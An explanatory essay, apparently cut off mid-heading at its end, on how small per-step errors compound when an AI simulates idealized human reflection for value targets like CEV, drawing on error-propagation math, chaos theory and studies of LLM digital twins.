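# How errors accumulate in approximate simulations of idealized human reflection

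## What is simulated and where errors enter

An idealized-value target is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI), defined by what people would want after reflection under specified good conditions. The designers describe a process, such as a person thinking for centuries with access to all the relevant facts, and build the AI to pursue whatever that process would conclude, rather than a list of values they wrote themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. On the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page, the typical case is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The approach is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people endorse.

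People disagree about what is good, they change their minds, and their descendants will probably find some present-day practices appalling. A fixed list of principles would preserve today's mistakes, which is why the outcome of ideal reflection is an attractive target for an AI. But nobody can carry out centuries of ideal reflection to find the answer. An AI with this target would have to simulate the reflection or infer where it leads, and any inaccuracy in that work would become an inaccuracy in its goal.

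### Two proposals

The best-known target of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The step from the real Fred to the informed Fred is so small that people hardly notice it. If Fred were instead a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like, and different possible Freds would end up with different answers.

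Under CEV, an AI should do what all of humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had grown up further together, and it should act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the mechanism for estimating these wishes, which he calls "the dynamic". It takes in a description of a person, either a full readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind, and returns an estimate of that person's volition. In principle, the dynamic should estimate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a mind, had it think for a year, or watched its opinions over fifty years of growing up.

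The process can also run in rounds. One asks what a person would count as wisdom after learning more and thinking faster, then asks that wiser person the same question, and repeats this until the answer stops changing. Yudkowsky meant the result to be a first draft that could replace the procedure that produced it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an alignment reference site, recommends CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can aim a very advanced AI at a complicated target.

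Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a narrower and more exact construction in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), using one human in place of humankind. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes it as follows. The construction starts with high-resolution data about a real person and defines a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that would match those data. This virtual person is imagined to have a very large amount of computing power and the ability to make copies of himself. He would eventually report his values as a utility function, which scores possible worlds by how good they are, and that function becomes the AI's goal.

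All of this is a definition, and it picks out an answer even if nobody runs it, just as "the 10^100th digit of pi" picks out a digit that nobody has computed. Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he wrote that he knew of no earlier precise specification of a goal that met the standard of "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously end in disaster.

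### Steps, trajectories and an example

Both proposals rely on long periods of thinking, which are easier to analyze in steps. A reflective step is one unit of simulated thought that may change the person's views, such as hearing an argument, spending an afternoon on a problem, or talking with a copy of themselves. The reference trajectory is the sequence of views that the real person would pass through under the specified conditions. The AI takes its goal from the endpoint of this trajectory, which is the view the person holds when their views stop changing or the reflection reaches its specified end.

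In symbols, let xₜ stand for the person's state of mind after t steps, eₜ for whatever the surroundings supply at that step, and f for the way this person's thinking responds. Then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, eₜ),

and after T steps the endpoint is x_T. A simulation has its own version of every item on the right-hand side, and each version can be slightly off.

Suppose the person is Nadia, who must decide, among other things, how far a good future should preserve existing cultures when doing so limits the choices of people born into them. We represent her view as one number between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to individual freedom, with the rest going to preserving cultures. She starts at 0.50 and takes 1,000 reflective steps. On the reference trajectory she ends at 0.45, and she would let a community with a dying language require its children to learn it. The AI's model of Nadia is excellent, but at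 each step it gives freedom 0.0001 more weight than she would.

Nobody inspecting a single step would notice the error, but if the thousand errors simply add up, the simulated Nadia ends at 0.55 and strikes down the language requirement. The numbers are invented, and no real person's values fit on a line. The per-step error, written ε, is the departure that one simulated step adds given the same starting point. Here it is tiny but always points the same way, which makes it bias. If the model had leaned at random toward freedom at some steps and toward culture at others, the error would have been noise, and most of it would have cancelled.

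The reference trajectory may not be a single path. Yudkowsky points out that chance events at the quantum level rule out a perfect simulation of a person, however much computing power is available, and that a mind's future may be open even in principle. He calls the resulting range of outcomes "spread". The real Nadia, for example, might finish anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50, depending on which book she happened to pick up in the second year. In that case the reference is a range with probabilities attached, and a difference between two simulated runs does not indicate an error. The simulation is in error when its whole range is in the wrong place or has the wrong width.

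### Four sources of error

The starting model may differ from Nadia. For example, the data might omit that her grandmother was among the last speakers of a language, so the model starts her at 0.52. This error enters once, before the simulated reflection begins. Christiano's construction is exposed to it because it selects the simplest model that fits the data, and the data cover only an ordinary life. Many models could match that record and still behave differently in the four-hundredth year of uninterrupted thought, and the simplest is not guaranteed to behave as Nadia would.

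The simulation needs a **rule of change**, which describes how Nadia responds to arguments she has never met. Even a perfect snapshot of her current beliefs would not show how much a moving story about a lost language would shift her, or whether she would give way or dig in when a clever opponent pressed her. The simulation uses the rule at every step, so an error in it is repeated a thousand times. The 0.0001 in the example is an error of this kind.

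**The environment.** Someone has to turn the phrases "knows the relevant facts" and "talks with well-informed people" into particular facts, presented in a particular order by particular people. June Ku, discussing a related design in which simulated continuations of a brain take part in a parliamentary procedure, accepts that the simulation has to place the brain in some circumstance, which "brings its own influences". Choosing the circumstance is part of defining the target, so a poor choice is a fault of the definition. A simulation adds a further error when it gets the chosen circumstance wrong, for example by giving Nadia a false history of language revival or surrounding her with copies that agree with her too readily.

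Environmental errors are a bigger problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) than for a design with one thinker. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate a person who decides everything in isolation, so each simulated person's surroundings include other simulated people. A flaw in one person's model becomes an environmental error for everyone that person talks to. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but added that individual volition is no easier.

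Simulating a thousand steps of reflection may take too much computation, so the AI may jump from step 0 to a guess about step 100, or run a few steps and extend the trend. If an argument at step 60 would have changed Nadia's mind, the jump misses it. Skipping steps can be harmless if the forecaster knows where people like Nadia usually end up, but nobody has records of where people end up after this much reflection. Yudkowsky expected the AI to leave out a lot of fine detail anyway, since much of it would only add to the spread. He also saw a moral reason to leave it out, because a detailed enough simulation might itself be a conscious person. Banning such simulations would limit how accurate the AI's simulations could be, and might also bias them systematically, for instance on which simulations count as conscious.

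Errors in the rule, the environment and the shortcuts all contribute to ε. An error in the starting model is a difference that exists before the first step. How later steps change an existing difference is a separate question, and depends on how reflection itself behaves.

### Mistakes that belong to the person

Suppose that at step 300 the simulated Nadia accepts a slick but invalid argument. If the real Nadia would have accepted it too, the acceptance is part of the reference trajectory, and a flawless simulation would reproduce it. The mistake may be an excellent reason to distrust the target, but it is not evidence of a fault in the simulation, and greater accuracy will not remove it.

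Any remedy has to come from the specified conditions, and Yudkowsky's conditions are partly an attempt to provide one. In another of the Fred cases, Fred decides to murder a man named Steve and offers a high-minded justification, but the real cause is hatred, which Fred believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. If Fred is extrapolated as the person he wishes he were, with less hatred, he rejects the plan. That correction is part of the target because the definition includes it. If an AI quietly fixed Nadia's invalid argument when the specified conditions didn't provide for such help, it would move her off the reference trajectory, which would be a modeling error even if the fix were sound.

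It is hard to tell the two apart from outside. A shocking endpoint proves little, because moral growth can also lead to shocking conclusions. Yudkowsky observes that Americans of 1800, including abolitionists, would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and he considers it guaranteed that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people alive now. Nor can we rely on an endpoint because it seems reassuring. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. Such a judge might well stop a catastrophe, but couldn't tell whether 0.45 or 0.55 was Nadia's, because both look equally reasonable.

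### An exact definition and an estimated answer

Christiano's version defines the goal mathematically, which settles what the question is but still leaves two sources of error. The formula may exactly describe someone slightly different from Nadia, in which case even a perfect calculation would return the wrong person's conclusions. The AI also cannot do the calculation, so it acts on its estimate of what the calculation would return.

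*Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital post from Christiano's writings on AI control, defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the author would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI must estimate U, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U over the possibilities, weighted by how probable the AI thinks they are. The post also suggests scoring actions directly by the same idealized judgment, so that the reflection would also work out how to weigh consequences. The post argues that as long as the AI is unsure what the reflection would conclude, it will behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty.

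That protection is real but limited. Suppose an irreversible law against all cultural requirements is worth +10 if Nadia's endpoint favors freedom and −100 if it does not, while waiting is worth 0. An AI that is 90% sure of the pro-freedom endpoint values the law at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it waits. At 99%, the value is +8.9, and the AI goes ahead. The protection therefore depends on the accuracy of the confidence figure, which comes from the same model of Nadia as the estimate itself. If that model has an unrecognized bias toward freedom, the bias both shifts the estimate and inflates the confidence. Running the model a hundred more times will not help, because every run has the same bias. The AI can check its forecast of what Nadia will say next week against what she does say, but it cannot check its forecast of step 900 this way, because no one has ever lived through that step.

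Yudkowsky suggests that an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would find between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition, and that this could be enough for a limited set of emergency measures. Averaging over billions of people reduces noise in the individual models, but it doesn't remove any bias they share from a common method. Yudkowsky would also have a young AI suspend itself or call a programmer, rather than guess, if the spread and self-contradiction in people's extrapolated wishes grew too large. But the AI computes that spread from its own model, and a thousand nudges of 0.0001 in the same direction need not widen it at all.

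The outcome for the simulated Nadia therefore depends on whether her further thinking shrinks or enlarges the small push from each step. It also depends on how far from 0.45 she can finish before the AI is pursuing a goal that the real Nadia would refuse to call hers.

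## How an error carries over from one step to the next

After t steps, the simulated Nadia's view differs from the real Nadia's by some amount dₜ. The next step changes that gap in two ways. First, the simulated Nadia thinks slightly differently from the real one, which adds at most ε to the gap. Second, she starts the step from a different view, so even if she thought exactly like the real Nadia, reflection might shrink or widen the gap. One step of reflection multiplies an existing difference by the growth factor, L.

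Write yₜ for the simulated view and g for the model's version of f, and give both Nadias the same surroundings, so that eₜ can drop out of the notation. Then

|yₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁| = |g(yₜ) − f(xₜ)| ≤ |g(yₜ) − f(yₜ)| + |f(yₜ) − f(xₜ)|.

On the right, |g(yₜ) − f(yₜ)| compares the model with the real person from the same starting point, so it is at most ε. The other term compares the real person with herself from two starting points, so it is at most L·dₜ. Therefore

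dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + ε.

Numerical analysts use the same inequality when a computer follows a differential equation in small steps. Mirzaei (2023), in *Numerical Solution of ODEs*, splits the error after each step into a newly introduced part and a propagated part, then applies the inequality over and over. For Nadia, with a starting error of d₀, this gives

d_T ≤ Lᵀ·d₀ + ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the errors from the steps total at most ε/(1 − L) however long the reflection lasts. If L is exactly 1, they total εT. If L is above 1, they total ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially. *On the Role of Strain and Vorticity in Numerical Integration Error* (2026) proves the last formula by induction, since multiplying the formula for k steps by L and adding ε gives the formula for k + 1 steps.

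### Nadia after a thousand steps

In this example, Nadia's model is cruder than before, with ε = 0.001, and runs for 1,000 steps. The table shows the results for errors that all point the same way, errors that vary at random, and a starting error of 0.02 (the missing grandmother) with no further errors.

| Growth factor L | Same direction every time | Random, typical size | Starting error of 0.02 becomes |
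|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.007 | under 0.000001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.01 | 2,100 | 150 | 420 |

With L = 0.99, the simulated Nadia ends somewhere between 0.35 and 0.55. This range is worrying because at 0.55 she strikes down the language requirement. It would be no wider after 10,000 steps, though, because her reflection halves any existing error about every 69 steps. Nearly all of the final error therefore comes from the last 300 steps, and the model's early omission of her grandmother has little effect on the result.

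With L = 1, the bound is as wide as the whole scale, so it does not rule out any error. With L = 1.01, the bound exceeds the width of the scale at about step 240, so the 2,100 cannot be a distance between two views. The earliest mistakes now matter most, because reflection multiplies the error from step 1 by about 20,000.

These three Nadias would be very hard to tell apart in conversation. If two versions of each Nadia differ by 0.1, then after one more step they would differ by 0.099, 0.1 and 0.101 respectively.

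The recurrence must fail at some point, because no real error can reach 2,100 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Forecast error growth* (2024) describes the same problem in meteorology. An early model of forecast error by Leith combined exponential growth with a constant contribution from the forecasting model's own faults, which is the recurrence above in continuous time. Leith's model works only for short periods because the error it predicts never levels off. A later version by Dalcher and Kalnay adds a maximum error, and it closely matched the errors of a leading European forecasting center out to ten days. This is decent evidence that the form of the recurrence suits at least one complicated system, as long as the errors are still small compared with the range of possible outcomes.

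### Noise cancels and bias does not

The 0.03 in the middle row comes from adding variances. If each step adds an independent error of typical size ε that averages zero, the variance after T steps is Tε², and the typical error is its square root, ε√T. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that is 0.001 × 31.6, or about 0.03, so Nadia ends near 0.42 or 0.48. If all thousand errors had the same sign, they would add up to 1.

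Computer arithmetic is a clean test of how errors accumulate, because a computer rounds nearly every result. In the worst case, the rounding errors in a calculation with n operations all go in the same direction, and the total error grows with n. *A Probabilistic Approach to Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Dahlqvist, Salvia and Constantinides, 2019) points out that worst-case rounding errors can be extremely rare in practice. *Error Analysis of Sum-Product Algorithms under Stochastic Rounding* (2024) studies computers that round up or down at random, with the odds set so that the errors average zero, and derives bounds that grow with √n and hold with high probability. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) reports experiments on sums in which such bounds were about ten times too high but grew at the right rate.

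Stochastic rounding is unbiased by design, though, and nobody knows how to build a model of Nadia with that guarantee. Even in arithmetic, *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) warns that the assumptions behind the square-root rule may fail. Any error in her rule of change recurs at every step, so much of it is likely to be bias. *Deterministic treatment of model error in geophysical data assimilation* (2015) describes the effect in weather models, where the average difference between the true and modeled rates of change makes the forecast drift steadily, while purely random model error does not shift the average forecast.

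Most simulations will have both noise and bias. Suppose the model of Nadia has noise of 0.001 and a bias of 0.0001 per step. After 100 steps, each has contributed about 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the bias has contributed 0.1 and the noise 0.03, and after 10,000, the bias has contributed ten times as much as the noise. Detecting the bias early would be tedious, because averaging 100 comparisons with the real Nadia only reduces the noise to the size of the bias. It would take several hundred comparisons to be confident that the bias exists.

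Cancellation also helps much less when L is above 1. The typical error at L = 1.01 is still 150, which is off the scale, because reflection magnifies the first hundred or so errors so much that all the later ones together are too small to cancel them.

### Sensitive dependence

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz once restarted a computer simulation of the weather by typing in numbers from a printout. According to the APS (American Physical Society), one of these numbers was .506127 in the computer's memory but .506 on the printout. Lorenz assumed the difference was too small to matter, but according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, the rounding errors kept "steadily amplifying until they dominated the solution". In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) later showed that when a system stays within bounds and never settles into repetition, slightly different starting states ordinarily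 evolve into considerably different ones.

This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the defining property of chaos. The distance between two neighboring trajectories grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, so over many steps e^λ takes the place of L. Neighbors separate when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) demonstrates both cases with a one-line equation for a population. At a growth setting of 2.7, λ is negative. At 3.9 it is positive, and two runs with almost identical starting values look the same for thirty generations but have little in common by the fortieth. A check of only the first thirty generations would miss this divergence.

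Better accuracy buys surprisingly little here. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the standard estimate of the prediction horizon, the time before an initial error δ grows to the largest acceptable error Δ:

T_p ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

When L is greater than 1, the number of steps before the bound reaches a given error grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's accuracy. For Nadia at L = 1.01, if the largest acceptable error is 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound reaches that limit after about 70 steps. With a model ten times as accurate, it takes about 240 steps, and with one a hundred times as accurate, about 460. Each further tenfold improvement adds roughly 230 more. Keeping the bound within 0.1 for all 1,000 steps would require a model about 20,000 times as accurate as the original. If L were exactly 1, a model ten times as accurate would be enough.

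Greater initial accuracy may gain even less time than the logarithmic formula predicts, because the formula assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink, there is a limit to how far ahead one can predict, however small the initial error. Suppose an error takes a day to double from 0.05 to 0.1, half a day to double from 0.025 to 0.05, a quarter of a day for the doubling before that, and so on. These times add up to two days, so even an immeasurably small error reaches 0.1 within two days. Minds might have a similar limit, since a half-heard word can decide which thought comes next and thoughts follow one another in seconds, but nobody has measured this.

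### Wrong in detail, right about the region

Nobody can forecast the weather in Oslo for a particular day in January two years from now, but it will probably be cold. Nadia's reflection could be similar. Her views might move chaotically between 0.40 and 0.50, with each new argument moving her elsewhere in the range, while something firmer in her character keeps her within it. A simulation then could not find her exact view at step 1,000, but it could get the range right, and a range is all that the reference trajectory provides if Yudkowsky is right about spread. The recurrence does not capture this possibility because it compares two positions.

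A mathematical result supports the hope. Boffetta and colleagues explain that, for one well-behaved class of chaotic systems, the computed trajectory stays near some true trajectory, though not the one the computer was supposed to follow. The long-run statistics are therefore accurate. In Nadia's case, the simulated reflection would be one she could have had if she had started from a slightly different state of mind.

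But the same review contains a counterexample. One rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 4 and keeps the fractional part. When the rule is applied repeatedly, the results move chaotically over the whole interval. The point 2/3 maps to itself, but nearby points move away from it. A second rule differs only between 5/8 and 17/24, a twelfth of the interval, where it moves points very close to 2/3 toward it. Under this rule, almost every starting value ends up at 2/3 and stays there. The two rules give identical results until a run first lands in the altered stretch, and narrowing that stretch can delay the difference for as long as one likes.

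A simulated Nadia with this kind of fault would keep passing tests until she reached the one subject on which the model was wrong, and after that she would never change her mind again. So a simulation can be accurate at most steps and still end up in the wrong region in the long run. Whether human reflection contains such traps is a separate question.

The same review describes a more encouraging case, in which a fast chaotic variable is coupled to a slow, regular one. The error in the fast variable soon grows as large as the variable's whole range. From then on, the fast variable affects the slow one like random noise, and the slow variable's error grows only with the square root of time. If the coupling is ten times weaker, the slow variable stays predictable for a hundred times as long. Boffetta and colleagues compare this with a small asteroid among planets. The asteroid's path may be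 chaotic, but its pull on the planets is so weak that their positions remain predictable for a very long time.

Perhaps Nadia's stream of thought is hard to predict, like an asteroid's path, while the weight she gives to freedom is stable, like a planet's orbit. People mean roughly this when they say that someone's mood changes daily but their values don't. But this holds only if passing thoughts affect her values weakly and their effects average out. An argument that converts her in an afternoon has a strong effect that doesn't average out.

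### Does a mind have a growth factor?

Defining L requires a measure of the distance between two states of mind, and there is no agreed measure. The choice of measure can determine which regime applies.

Suppose Nadia's state of mind has two parts, the weight she gives to freedom and a factual belief about how many endangered languages recover. At each step, nine tenths of any existing error in each part survives, and the full factual error is also added to the error in the weight. If we measure distance by adding the two errors together, a factual error of 0.01 produces a total error of 0.019 one step later, so L is 1.9 and the bound grows without limit. If we instead count factual errors twenty times as heavily, the total shrinks by at least 5% at every step, so L is 0.95 and the bound has a ceiling. Under either measure, Nadia's errors behave the same way: the factual error pushes her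 weight off by almost 0.04 at the peak before both errors fade.

*A Conditioning Function for the Convergence of Numerical ODE Solvers* (Viswanath, 1998) addresses this problem in general form. When errors are measured with an ordinary distance, a process that shrinks them in the long run may still enlarge them over a single step, and assuming the worst at each step then gives a bound that grows exponentially. Viswanath instead constructs a special measure that falls steadily along the true solutions. This is possible for equations that can be written down, but nobody can write down f for a person.

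L also varies. Nadia may be immovable on whether torture is wrong but easily swayed on how to value a language with four speakers. Her growth factor could stay low for months and then jump when she begins to doubt something fundamental. Averaging L over such periods is misleading. Suppose 100 steps with L = 0.9 alternate with 100 steps with L = 1.05, and ε = 0.001. The average factor is about 0.97, which would put the ceiling on the error at 0.036. But new errors keep arriving, so the steps with L = 0.9 can't shrink the error below about 0.01. From there, the error can grow to the full width of the scale within 73 steps at L = 1.05.

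Boffetta and colleagues find the same effect in noisy systems, where long periods of shrinking errors can't make up for the periods when errors grow. Viswanath constructs systems that recover from any single small disturbance, but whose errors grow exponentially when the disturbances continue. Similarly, a person who always returns to her old view after one bad argument might still drift far from it after a thousand slightly bad ones.

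L may be less dangerous than the discussion so far suggests, because a worst-case bound can be far larger than the actual error. The bound assumes that the largest growth factor that could occur anywhere occurs at every step. Mirzaei works through a case in which a computer takes 25 steps along a curve that decays toward zero. The general bound on the error is 14.74, but the actual error is 0.003. The general bound uses only the size of the system's response to an error and ignores its direction, which here is back toward the right answer. A bound that takes account of the direction gives 0.5. Viswanath says that bounds of the general kind are useful for proving that a method converges and "of hardly any other use". The 2,100 in the table therefore shows what a small amount of consistent amplification could do, and is not a forecast. Whether it matters in practice depends on whether reflection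 amplifies errors consistently.

A bad starting state and a bad rule for updating it can produce similar errors, so watching a simulation go wrong doesn't show which is at fault. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to improve past forecasts by GraphCast, a weather model trained on historical data, by adjusting only the starting conditions. The forecasts stayed useful for at least 33 days, more than twice the usual limit. But Vonich and Hakim (2026), reviewing this work in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, note that the adjusted conditions cut GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86% on average, while cutting those of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. Some of the adjustments were evidently compensating for GraphCast's own faults. In their new experiments, adjusting the model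 instead of the starting conditions worked about equally well.

Someone could make the same mistake with Nadia if they adjusted her starting views until the simulation reproduced her diary, then trusted it for the next nine hundred steps. Vonich and Hakim get better results by accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improves both models' forecasts, which narrows the gap between the models' gains from 64% to 10%. Two independently built models of Nadia might offer a similar check, unless they shared a bias. But the weather researchers could also compare their forecasts with the actual weather, and there is no such record for Nadia's later steps.

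The simulation's own behavior can't replace that knowledge. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the true system's. It also forecast the slow variables about seven times better than a network trained on the full data. The coarse network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth.

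This lends some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI would leave out fine detail, since a coarse model of Nadia might predict her broad values better than a detailed one. But it also means that small differences can shrink in the simulation without shrinking in the person. An engineer could start the simulated Nadia at 0.50 and again at 0.51, watch the two runs converge, and conclude that L is below 1, but that would be the growth factor of the simulation only. Measuring how fast the simulation departs from Nadia herself requires answers from her, at least for the first few steps.

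## How accurately current models simulate a person and a single change of mind

Researchers can compare a simulation with the real person for single steps of reflection. They ask people for their views, sometimes give them arguments to read and ask again, and then have a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) predict each person's answers. They call a model that answers as one particular person a digital twin. Comparing the twin's predictions with the first round of answers measures the starting model's error, d₀ in the recurrence. Comparing its predictions with the second round measures ε, provided the twin began the step from the person's real view.

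### Digital twins of real people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, as that person. Participants took the survey themselves and retook it two weeks later to measure how consistent their own answers were. In the original version, which used GPT-4o, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own.

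The team has since repeated the exercise with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Using the interview alone, the twins picked the person's exact answer 69.4% of the time. This rose to 72.8% when they also had the person's answers to other survey questions. The people themselves repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the best twins are now 92% as accurate as the retest. That ratio overstates how much the twins capture about each person, because picking the most common answer to every question, with no knowledge of the person, is right 59.3% of the time. The best twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest.

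The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help the twins predict these choices. No twin did better than guessing the average choice for everyone, and the twins' choices were closer than people's to whatever earned the most money. How someone divides money with a stranger is arguably better evidence of their values than how they describe themselves, so this failure may matter more than the survey scores when the target is a person's idealized values.

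A broader test gave much worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new preregistered studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and on their digital twins. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, the researchers correlated people's answers with their twins' answers. The average correlation was 0.197, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

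### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

Suppose Nadia and her neighbor Tom rate the statement "children should learn their grandparents' language" from 1 to 5. Nadia answers 5, Tom answers 3, and both of their twins answer 4. Each twin is off by one point out of a possible four, which counts as 75% accuracy. This accuracy comes entirely from how people in general answer the question, and the twins' answers contain no information about how Nadia differs from Tom.

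In Peng and colleagues' data, accuracy measured this way was 74.8% for twins with all 500 answers, 74.6% for twins with only 14 demographic facts, and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation, however, rose with more information, from 0.08 with none to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with all 500 answers. The extra answers made the model somewhat better at ranking people but hardly better at predicting what each person would say.

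Ahn, Mao and Lee (*Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026) compared twins with a rule that predicts the average human answer for everyone. The rule beat the twins in all four datasets. In one of them, it reached 92.6% of people's own retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026) likewise conclude that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differs from the average.

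An AI could therefore mistake a simulation of an average person for a simulation of Nadia. That mistake matters because much of what distinguishes people from the average seems to be stable. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance in their departures from the average answer, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variance. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, Nadia might be more traditional than most people about languages and less traditional about marriage. The twins' predictions recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

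These errors look like noise only when we compare many people. Some twins answer too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels in a survey average. In a simulation of one person's reflection, though, the error is a bias. It would probably be similar next month, because the person's view is stable and the model keeps getting it wrong.

Some twins do better. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, the best twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from a German household survey that asks each person more than 900 questions a year. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation from the 19 studies, probably because the models had people's answers to many questions related to the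 test questions. Ahn and colleagues find that twins recover far more of a person's individual views on policy questions than on other questions.

This gives some hope for the first steps of Nadia's reflection, when the questions will resemble ones she has already answered. But by step 900 she may be considering questions nobody has ever asked her. Collecting more data about her would help less and less, since Kinzinger and Hartmann found diminishing returns once their twins had the most informative three quarters of the available answers.

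### Errors that point the same way

Peng and colleagues describe five biases in their twins. The twins stay too close to the answer the model would give without any information about the person, and rely too heavily on demographic stereotypes. They are less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people with strong political views. They are more trusting of others and more comfortable with technology than the people they represent. They are also too rational and too well informed.

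Pooling many people doesn't solve the problem. The average twin differed significantly from the average person on 105 of the 164 outcomes, so an AI that extrapolated the whole of humankind, as CEV requires, could still start from an inaccurate model of people. Better data, from combining interviews and surveys, let Park and colleagues roughly halve seven of the eight distortions they measured, but the excess rationality in the economic games didn't shrink.

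Excess rationality is an error in a simulation of idealized reflection, because any improvement in Nadia's reasoning is supposed to come from the specified conditions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report an example that is close to ethics. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and in a standard vaccine scenario about 45% refuse a vaccine for this reason. Among the twins, the refusal rate was between 0.2% and 9.4% for the five models whose rates they give. The real Nadia may see a large moral difference between suppressing a language and letting it die. A twin that errs in this way might see almost no difference, and it would carry that error into every argument on the subject.

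### One update, person by person

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) isolates a single change of mind. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. For each topic, they read three Reddit comments and then answered again, which gave 1,173 updates. Six models simulated every update, using the person's initial answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic data and personality scores, along with the same three comments. Because each simulation started from the person's real view, the difference between the simulated and real final answers directly measures ε.

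The table converts the results to Nadia's scale of 0 to 1. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the middle column but not in the right-hand column.

| Model | Size of average error, with cancellation | Average size of error, without cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.005 | 0.16 |
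| GPT-5 Mini | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Only Llama's average error was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. The other models' errors on individuals were large but had no detectable overall direction, which suggests noise. The right-hand column also overstates ε somewhat, because people's answers on a five-point scale vary randomly in ways that even a perfect simulation couldn't predict.

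However, a study of this size can't rule out biases that would matter over a long reflection. Judging by the published significance figures, even Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the smallest individual errors, could have a bias of up to about 0.02. Detecting a bias of 0.001, the per-step error in the earlier table, would take roughly 300,000 updates.

Errors on different topics also cancel out in the near-zero averages. On universal basic income, Gemini 3 Flash's twins lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement favored a basic income, but by only 0.05 points when it opposed one. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points. The wording affected how far the twins moved much more than how far the participants did. If the AI kept asking Nadia's twin the question in the same words, this error would recur at every step.

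People tended to keep their views. All six models changed their simulated stances more often than people did, but usually by less. A twin of Nadia would therefore make many small adjustments where she would keep her view for months and then change it substantially in an afternoon. Most of the models also put too many people in the neutral middle and too few at the extremes. Unlike adjustments in random directions, which would be noise, a steady pull toward the middle is a bias for anyone whose settled view is near one end.

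The results depended heavily on giving the models each person's real initial stance. When the models had to guess that stance and update from the guess, the final stances of all six differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic and personality data made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where each new round starts from a view that the real person may not hold.

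### Which arguments persuade

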